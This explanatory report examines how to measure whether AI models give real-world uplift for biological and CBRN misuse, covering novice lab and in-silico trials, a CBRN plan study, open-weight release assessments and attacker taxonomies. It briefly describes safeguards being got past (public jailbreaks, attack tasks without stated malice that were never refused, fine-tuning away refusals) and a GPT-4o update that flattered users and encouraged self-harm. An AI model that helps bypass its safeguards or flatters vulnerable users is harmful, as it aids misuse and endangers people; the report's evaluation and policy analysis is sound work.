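A benchmark measures how a model responds to a well-written question. The p in the risk formula is the chance that a person succeeds with the model's help, which also depends on what that person asks, believes and manages to do. Three studies published in 2026 measured this chance more directly by comparing people who had AI models with people who had only the internet. Two of them tested largely the same models and got very different results.

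### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 the best models were beating specialists on biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of its kind to find out whether such models would help a beginner in a laboratory.

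The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They all took a four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Staff gave them goals but no instructions, and the scientists who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

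The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the skills needed to make a virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with models did so, compared with five without. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
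|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, models did significantly improve success at growing cells, from 63% to 80%, but one significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence. People with models also finished that task about six days earlier and got further in 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

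The trial could easily have missed a real effect on the main measure. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only 36% of the time. A standard calculation suggests that detecting it 90% of the time would take roughly 430 people per group.

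After the trial, the researchers fitted a Bayesian model that pools the results from all five tasks, allows for differences between tasks and between people, and gives a range of plausible effects instead of a yes or no. The best estimate was that AI help multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices could do a task with the internet alone, about 14% could do it with models, with a plausible range of 7% to 26%. The probability that models helped at all was about 86%.

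Hong and colleagues concluded that mid-2025 models gave novices a modest benefit but did not substantially increase how many completed complex procedures. They also concluded that there was a gap between benchmark results and practical use. The upper bound of about 2.6 is probably the most useful number for a risk assessor, because it makes a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. However, it applies only to those models and to novices who had eight weeks.

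Experts had expected more than the trial found. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. Their median prediction was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%.

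Respondents to the same survey estimated how much uplift in a laboratory would affect real-world risk. The median respondent put the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%, and those who later learned the trial's result lowered it to 0.2%. If a future trial found that models increased novices' success from 5% to 25%, the estimate would rise to 0.7%. Respondents therefore thought that a fivefold increase in novices' success would only roughly double the risk. These are opinions about a very rare event, but they suggest that harm need not rise in proportion to ability.

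### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

Some people took the trial as evidence that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn through practice and can't easily write down, is important. Others thought the models weren't good enough. Which explanation is right matters for future releases, because better models can correct bad advice but may do little to make up for a user's lack of hands-on skill.

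Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations with models and their laboratory notebooks for an explanation. They focused on DNA assembly, which begins with choosing materials and a method, and this step needs no laboratory skill. In the original analysis, 60 participants with access to models requested materials, and 56 of them asked for the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, so the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle.

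The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 people used the wrong materials and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was about 41%, not 21%.

If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole group, twice the actual rate. This estimate is probably too high, since people who found the right plan may also have been more careful at the bench, but it suggests that accurate advice alone could have made a large difference.

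Hong and colleagues had also noticed the bad advice. Participants with models submitted their first requests sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right materials. Between weeks two and eight, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what a procedure should look like.

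According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and they handle badly written questions better. A repeat of the trial might therefore show more uplift, even with equally inexperienced participants.

### Novices who beat experts on a computer

The second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), involved no laboratory work. Its 57 novices worked on problems from eight biology benchmarks and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program, and most did a single task, either with models or without. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available to participants in the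 laboratory trial.

Models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of about three and a half. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. On a virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

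The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result does not show that the novices would beat experts who had more time. The novices were also unreliable despite beating the experts, since a score of 27.7% means that almost three quarters of their answers were wrong. When novices said they were completely sure of an answer, they were right only about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without them.

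Models working alone often did better than the people using them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with models scored 25.3%, although the novices could have copied the models' answers. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how well a novice will do with a model's help. But novices with models did better than the best model alone on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of difficult questions from many fields. They scored 27.8% on the questions they attempted, compared with 21.1% for the model.

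Much of the models' help may have been in finding the right information. On one long design problem, the researchers gave every participant the most important scientific paper, and the models no longer gave an advantage. Participants without models scored 58% and those with models scored 53%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This result is less reliable than the others because the instructions contained a mistake.

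Safeguards did little to hold the novices back. Nearly 90% of those with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer often hinders a user more than a refusal does, as we would expect from the earlier argument about checking.

### How both results can hold

The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, because their ranges overlap slightly. The low end of the computer study's range corresponds to accuracy rising from 5% to about 12%, a factor of 2.4, and the high end of the laboratory trial's range is a factor of 2.6. It would still be surprising if the true effects were the same.

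Part of the difference comes from the studies' baselines. Over half of the internet group in the laboratory trial grew cells, so even a perfect assistant could have multiplied the success rate by no more than 1.8. The novices in the computer study started at about 5%, which left far more room for improvement.

The work also differed from a written problem because participants still had to carry out the laboratory procedure after finding the right answer. Most people failed even with a workable plan for assembling DNA. They also had less time than 156 hours might suggest, because experiments take days and a mistake can mean starting again. A real attacker could keep trying for longer than eight weeks, which would probably raise success rates both with and without AI.

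Written questions are also easier to put to a model, because specialists have already described the problem in the right technical terms. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something looks wrong and then describe it. A photograph might have helped, but 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded one. Practice alone may not solve this, since people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

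Trusting the model also had different effects in the studies. In the computer study, novices who deferred to the models tended to do better, because the models were usually right more often than the novices were. In the laboratory study, following the models' advice on materials led many people to a plan that could not work. Novices who trust a model would benefit if a new one gave the right advice, so a modest improvement in accuracy could produce a large uplift without any change in the users' skill.

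### Attack plans judged by specialists

In a July 2026 study by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, 527 non-experts wrote plans for fictional attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, and 67 specialists judged the plans (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Most of the non-experts had some relevant coursework but no degree in the field.

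Some participants planned with the internet alone and others with a frontier model that had not yet been released. A third group planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. This design let the researchers measure both whether the model helped people create a plan and whether it helped them improve one. At least four specialists rated each plan without knowing whether the participant had used a model.

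The researchers set their thresholds in advance. They counted an improvement as material uplift if a measure of the plan's quality rose by at least 10% of its scale and the rise was statistically significant, for both new and revised plans. The specialists also assessed whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD, with a threshold of 10% of the work they rated.

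| Field | Share of instruction rated expert-level | Material uplift before mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The model passed the expert-instruction threshold in all four fields but gave material uplift only in the radiological field. Its instruction was equally good in the chemical field, so a benchmark that rated instruction quality would have made the two fields look equally worrying. In at least one field, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans, so it could help a person who was starting out and hinder one who already had a plan, or the reverse.

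The developer then trained the model further on examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. When the researchers repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is good evidence that the measures worked for a model on the developer's own servers, but it would be much weaker evidence for an open-weight release, because users could reverse the training and remove the filter.

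The strict definition of material uplift prevents false alarms but can miss real changes in risk. An increase in a plan's estimated chance of success from 2% to 9% would fall below the threshold, yet it would more than quadruple the expected number of successful attacks. Assessors of marginal risk therefore need to know the size of the change as well as whether it meets the threshold.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the specialists had to guess which would have worked. Such guesses may be unreliable, since virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do in the laboratory trial. The guesses are more useful for comparing plans with each other than for estimating how many attacks would succeed.

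### RAND's case that the risk is already here

In December 2025, Brent and McKelvey, two researchers at the American research institute RAND, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already made biological weapons more likely. They think safety assessments have relied too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the difficult chemistry needed to build a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document laboratory work, they identify the factors that make a technical project succeed and argue that a language model can put them into words.

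They then questioned three models from 2024, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on a procedure for making a virus. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person, and that the usual benchmarks give a false sense of security because they don't cover all the elements of success.

Critics reply that having instructions is very different from being able to follow them. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and by failing many times themselves. Engineering Biology in Cambridge accepts that AI may help with design but says that a weapons programme also has to test its work repeatedly in the physical world, where progress is much harder. The RAND dialogues can show that a model's guidance is accurate, but not that a beginner could use it.

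The laboratory trial partly supports both sides. It used newer models than Brent and McKelvey did and still found no large uplift, which counts against a strong reading of their claim. But about one novice in 15 completed all three core tasks using only the internet, and growing cells, which people had expected to depend on tacit knowledge, was much easier than the researchers had assumed. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that inexperience is a poor defence because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

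If they are right, the absolute risk is higher than many people thought, but AI isn't necessarily the reason. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate tasks, so their success doesn't show that they could have carried out a whole project on their own.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US government commission on biotechnology saw no meaningful increase in risk from AI beyond existing sources of information as of late 2024. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites a similar finding alongside research showing that models can give motivated people significant guidance. Both findings can be true, because a determined person might have found the same guidance elsewhere. Brent and McKelvey's evidence is mainly about what models can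 do. To show that a particular release adds risk, they would also have to show that people achieve more with it than with books, websites and the models they already have, including Llama 3.1 405B.

### Benchmarks that come closer to practice

Evaluators can also narrow the gap without running a trial. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what each test measured and which claims that supports. For example, a model that finds planted errors in written procedures, as in some of OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, may not be able to help a person whose experiment has failed.

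Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer distinguish between models. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology tasks are no longer informative, and that recent models have improved mainly on difficult tasks that are thought to matter more for real risks. An average over all the tasks could hide that improvement.

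Newer tests are designed to reflect the ambiguity of laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* uses 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity scientists face every day. For *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 real decisions from laboratory records and asked AI agents what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 met similar shares of the marking criteria (40.8% and 40.5%), but Astra typically took five minutes and Opus took 35.

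The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert might supply such a hint without thinking about it, while a novice wouldn't know that the agent needed one.

LabBench marks agents against what the laboratory decided, so it may penalise a sensible alternative. It also doesn't test whether a user can follow the agent's advice. A model could choose the right experiment but explain it so badly that a beginner carries it out incorrectly, and only a trial with people would reveal that.

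### Too slow for every release

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR published these figures in an article by one of the people who ran the trial, who thinks skilled staff are harder to find than money. The article estimates that one leading biology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, so the cost of a trial isn't exceptional. But a trial needs new participants and takes several weeks, while a benchmark can test a new model in hours or days.

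Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants got access to one of them, GPT-5, with about two weeks left. By the time the results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, companies had released even stronger models.

Automated tests are faster than human trials but may be inconclusive. Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 open and closed models for its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) and could not rule out that most had reached an early-warning level for biological and chemical risk. It said stronger claims would need a more detailed study of the threats.

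METR's article proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that developers run on each model between trials. Adding another model to a trial costs little once the participants are in place. The proposal assumes that a developer can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial reveals a problem. That is reasonable for a closed model, but a trial of an open model would have to finish before release.

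The age of the tested models matters less for estimating the baseline. Although open models lag behind closed ones, the best open models of late 2026 are probably more capable than anything the participants used in the summer of 2025. The trial therefore gives a conservative estimate of what a novice can already do with freely available AI, but it is much less useful for estimating what the next release would add.

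None of the three studies directly measured what a new model adds over an older one, because each compared AI with the internet.

In a pilot study from November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers made the more relevant comparison, between a newer model and an older one, on a harmless programming task. They randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The task suits a short trial because a computer can measure the result immediately. A similar laboratory trial would take much longer, but it could also use harmless tasks and give each group a different model. It would show whether a new model's higher score or lower error rate makes any difference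 to the people using it.

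## How developers and evaluators weigh these factors at release

In July 2026 the American company Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model meant for others to customise. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why the company considered the release safe. Because Inkling was not among the most capable models, the company mainly asked whether releasing its weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It considered a finding that Inkling did not advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it also examined whether the model's ability to handle images and sound, its customisability or its accessibility could make harmful capabilities easier to use.

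Thinking Machines listed customisation and accessibility, which are close to ease of fine-tuning and ease of inference, two of the three factors that OpenAI left out of its gpt-oss study. Thinking Machines did not list the third, hallucination.

### The evidence on Inkling

The company's own tests had three parts. The first measured Inkling's knowledge of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered a broad range of misuse, including tasks that involve using software tools. The third paired harmful requests with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio. Inkling and a smaller version, Inkling-Small, performed about as well as other open models in all three parts.

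Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for signs that the model might scheme or sabotage its work. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities, an approach it credits to OpenAI. Thinking Machines concluded that the release was "not likely to add material risk" beyond that of existing open models.

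This is plausible, since Z.ai had released the stronger GLM-5.2 a month earlier. But Thinking Machines published no figures for the three extra factors. Its test with images and audio comes closest to covering ease of use, but a model can refuse as often as its rivals and still be easier to use, for example because a beginner can photograph a failed experiment instead of describing it. The fine-tuning study is relevant to customisation but, like OpenAI's, does not report the cost of fine-tuning. The company also gives no running costs or hardware requirements, which would help readers judge accessibility.

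Customisation deserved the most attention because it is Inkling's main selling point. Willison quotes the company as saying that Inkling is not the strongest model available, open or closed, but is a good base for fine-tuning on Tinker, the company's hosted service. Someone who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them elsewhere avoids the company's supervision but must do more of the work. Willison also notes that Inkling's model card, the document describing the model and its tests, is much shorter than those American developers usually publish.

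### Opening a model in stages

A developer can recall a closed model if it turns out to be harmful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which, according to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading more than three million times a month.

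Thinking Machines therefore proposes widening access in stages. Selected defenders could use the model first, and vetted defenders could then fine-tune it on the developer's servers. Vetted researchers could study its internal workings, and the public could use a monitored version before the developer decided whether to release the weights. Hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary access, but the developer can still monitor customers and revoke their access.

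These stages could also supply the numbers missing from the Inkling assessment. On a hosted fine-tuning service, the developer can see how much training it takes to change the model's behaviour. Once the public is using the model, the developer can see how many tokens ordinary tasks take and which mistakes users fail to notice. It can then estimate adaptation costs, running costs and reliability while it can still keep the weights private.

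Thinking Machines did not use all these stages for Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the full weights were already on Hugging Face when fine-tuning on Tinker opened. The company has not decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, or how large a change in capability or accessibility should stop the process. It plans to publish a more detailed framework.

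### Most developers do less

Thinking Machines and OpenAI both did more than most developers. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in the RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices suit closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four other practices and checked them against 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

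*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes, citing the RAND paper among others, that developers seldom test open models under malicious fine-tuning, and adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously. Casper and colleagues surveyed the field before Inkling came out and found that gpt-oss was the only leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

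Some developers may test more than they publish, but later developers can't use unpublished results as a baseline. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with unmodified rival models because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. If each developer published a worst-case score for its own model and what it spent to reach it, later developers could compare modified models at little extra cost.

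### Government tests after release

The US government tests some open models, but its voluntary pre-release review seems to exclude them, according to *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. That was too late to affect the release, though an assessment at that point can still warn defenders and inform later decisions.

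CAISI's assessment covers four areas: overall capability, hacking, resistance to hijacking and safeguards. For each, it reports its own judgement and results alongside any claims by the developer. Z.ai, for example, had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On CAISI's private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, and CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai had published nothing to compare with CAISI's results in the other three areas.

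The section on safeguards goes furthest beyond measuring ability. CAISI wrote 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks but stated no malicious purpose. A developer who reported only the first result would make the model look much harder to misuse than it is.

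CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so counting the requests that get past refusals can overstate how much help the user receives. In biology, CAISI measured only compliance and detail, so a detailed but false answer would look as dangerous as a true one, although it might only waste a novice's time.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 includes Z.ai's 2025 revenue ($105 million) but has no section on the model's running costs, ease of fine-tuning or hallucination rate. CAISI could probably have added running costs with little extra work, since it ran the model on its own cloud servers. Britain's AISI published prices for the same model that month.

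### Which attacker?

An assessor with all of these measurements would still have to decide how much each one matters, which depends on who might misuse the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project from Tsinghua University, describes attackers by six attributes, each with five levels except equipment, which has four.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level |
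|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing apps | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the harmful field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who do everything | An institution of at least 100 people |
| Equipment | Whatever the public can get | Large facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months |

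The levels come from research on terrorism, cybercrime and weapons programmes. They allow 12,500 combinations, far too many to test, so a developer has to choose a few and say which ones. The attacker in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, who can retrain a model and has a seven-figure budget, is near the top for both skill and money.

Anthropic spent $4,400 removing refusals from GLM-5.3, which is more than four times the total budget of an attacker at the lowest funding level. Ease of adaptation therefore matters most for attackers with little money, unless somebody has already published a modified copy. In that case, the attacker needs only the skill and hardware to run it.

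Hallucination matters most for attackers who know too little about the field to spot false answers easily. An organisation with specialists can share the checking among them. A lone novice with plenty of money could hire help, but might not know that the answers need checking. Time matters too, because someone with only a month can recover from few failed experiments, however cheap the model is.

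The taxonomy also helps a tester decide whether to allow five attempts or a hundred, depending on which better represents what an attacker can sustain. The answer may differ between models. At AISI's prices, just under $1,000 would pay for a hundred runs on the simulated company network with DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 11 with Claude Opus 4.5.

The taxonomy is a limited guide to risk because it describes what attackers could do but not how many there are or what they want. Nobody has yet shown that assessors who use it make better predictions. Its main benefit is exposing hidden disagreements, since two companies that both report "low marginal risk" may have imagined very different attackers.

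### What company policies mention

The taxonomy also collects every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers, as they stood in April 2026. Several mention money or adaptation. Magic describes an attacker with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Meta says it takes monetary costs and access to computing into account in its assessments. Microsoft says testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those available to attackers, and G42 includes fine-tuning among the methods an attacker might use.

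Other policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and the Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia policies don't describe an attacker at all. Developers of major open models, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, have published very little of this kind, although they have the least control over their models after release.

None of the collected passages mentions how often a model is wrong. This is weak evidence about the policies as a whole, because the passages were selected only for their descriptions of attackers. But a company that assumes a novice attacker has a particular reason to measure how often its model gives false answers, since novices are the most likely to believe them.

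The baseline also appears in some policies. To reach OpenAI's High level in biology, a model must give novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift", help they would not otherwise have had. This definition could cover cost and reliability, because a cheaper or more truthful model could help novices who failed with existing ones, but it does not require testers to measure either.

### The case for relying on scores

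A developer could reasonably object that adding factors would make assessments worse. Benchmark scores are at least roughly comparable, whereas every assessor might choose and weigh the extra factors differently. Agencies that rate companies on their environmental and social record have this problem. A study cited in the taxonomy (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) found that the correlations between six agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and that differences in what the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38% of the disagreement. If AI developers could pick their own extra factors, they might pick those that made their models look safe.

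Developers could avoid most of these problems by reporting a short, fixed list of figures separately from the score: the cost per attempt, the cost of any fine-tuning they did and the share of answers that were wrong. Readers could then weigh the figures for the attacker they had in mind. The scores themselves aren't perfectly comparable, since testers use different prompts, tools and token budgets.

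Another advantage of scores is that developers have them before release, when they don't yet know what hosting companies will charge for an open model or what tools other people will build around it. But they know the model's size, and they can record how many tokens it used in their tests and how many hours of chip time they spent on malicious fine-tuning. They can also use answers they have already collected to count how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These figures need no new experiments, so the lack of a final market price doesn't justify omitting them.

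Benchmark scores correlate too loosely with the other factors to replace them. A more capable model often needs fewer attempts and makes fewer mistakes, so ranking models by score would often give the right order. But GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow hacking tasks at less than half the price per solved task, and larger models don't reliably have lower hallucination rates. The strongest models are also often the most expensive, so ability and price can have opposite effects on misuse risk.

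Prices and tools change quickly, which is probably the best argument for relying on scores. A developer might delay a release because the model is unusually cheap, only for a rival to match the price a month later, so cost should count for less when similar price cuts are likely soon. But scores go out of date too, as they did when Z.ai trained GLM-5.2's base model further. An assessor can account for both kinds of change by giving a date and a range, such as the cost per success now and after a tenfold fall in price.

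Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks. It also requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. A regulator could easily justify asking for token counts and fine-tuning costs that a developer already has, but would find it harder to justify requiring a two-million-dollar laboratory trial for every model. Benchmark scores are therefore a sensible first filter, particularly under conditions where they rank models correctly. Models that are unusually cheap to run, adaptable or reliable for their score warrant closer study.

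### What scores cannot settle

An evaluation score applies only to the version of a model that was tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that after a model passes an evaluation and is released, people can make many modified versions that would have failed it. Nobody has to test those versions before using them, and each generation of changes takes them further from the model the developer tested. Public sites already host millions of models, many of them modified from a fairly small number of original releases.

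Developers can also test modified versions of a model, as OpenAI and Thinking Machines did. This helps, but it covers only the changes the developer thought of and had the resources to test. The resulting score also doesn't measure how many people could make the same changes.

The machine-learning professor David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. That month, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

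This matters less for marginal risk than for absolute risk. To show that a release adds little risk, a developer only has to show that people can already get a model at least as dangerous, not that its own model is safe. Tests can show this fairly well, especially when most differences in the test conditions favour the developer's own model, as they did with gpt-oss. The argument fails if the existing model is stronger but too expensive for most attackers, and it offers no protection if the models people can already get are too dangerous.

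### Many small releases

Suppose every developer releases a model only if it scores no more than two points above the best open model. Ten models come out one after another. Each one's success rate on a harmful task is one point higher than its predecessor's, and each attempt costs 20% less. The table shows what someone could do with $1,000 if adaptation and checking were free.

| | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected successes |
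|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first release | 10% | $10.00 | 10 |
| After 1 release | 11% | $8.00 | 14 |
| After 5 releases | 15% | $3.28 | 46 |
| After 10 releases | 20% | $1.07 | 186 |

All ten developers follow the rule. By the end, the success rate has doubled, but the expected number of successes has risen almost nineteenfold because attempts have become much cheaper. Many tests could not detect the one-point difference between each model and the one before, because it is smaller than their margin of error.

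*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns that a series of open releases could reach High or even Critical levels of risk "even without any clear step change improvements". OpenAI thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at the same pace. Yet it gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene after release. That reasoning is odd, because the inability to intervene is also a reason to care about the total risk from the series, which nobody can withdraw once that risk is too high.

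One remedy is to keep the baseline fixed for a period. If the ten developers had compared their models with the best open model at the start of the series, the third release would have exceeded the two-point limit. Another remedy is to set an absolute limit on the harm that open models may enable, and to include costs when estimating that harm.

Both remedies are hard on the last developer to release a model. If the tenth developer holds its model back, people can still get 142 successes with the ninth. The tenth developer can fairly say that it is responsible for only 44 of the 186 successes, and that a rival may soon release something similar anyway. Holding back would achieve much more if the other developers had agreed to the same limit.

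Comparing finished models also misses how one release can help developers build the next. Axios reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training its Inkling model. Kimi K2.5 therefore made Inkling easier to build, an effect that tests of Kimi K2.5 alone would not have measured.

Better defences can reduce the risk of misuse. Thinking Machines argues that a model too risky to release today may become safe to release later, once organisations have patched their systems and can catch more attacks. An absolute limit should therefore depend on defences as well as on the models, and assessors would have to review it regularly. Governments are better placed than any single developer to set such a limit. Official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised that restricting the release of the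 most capable open models is one of the strongest safeguards. But according to the taxonomy's author, there is still no clear procedure for deciding when to do so.
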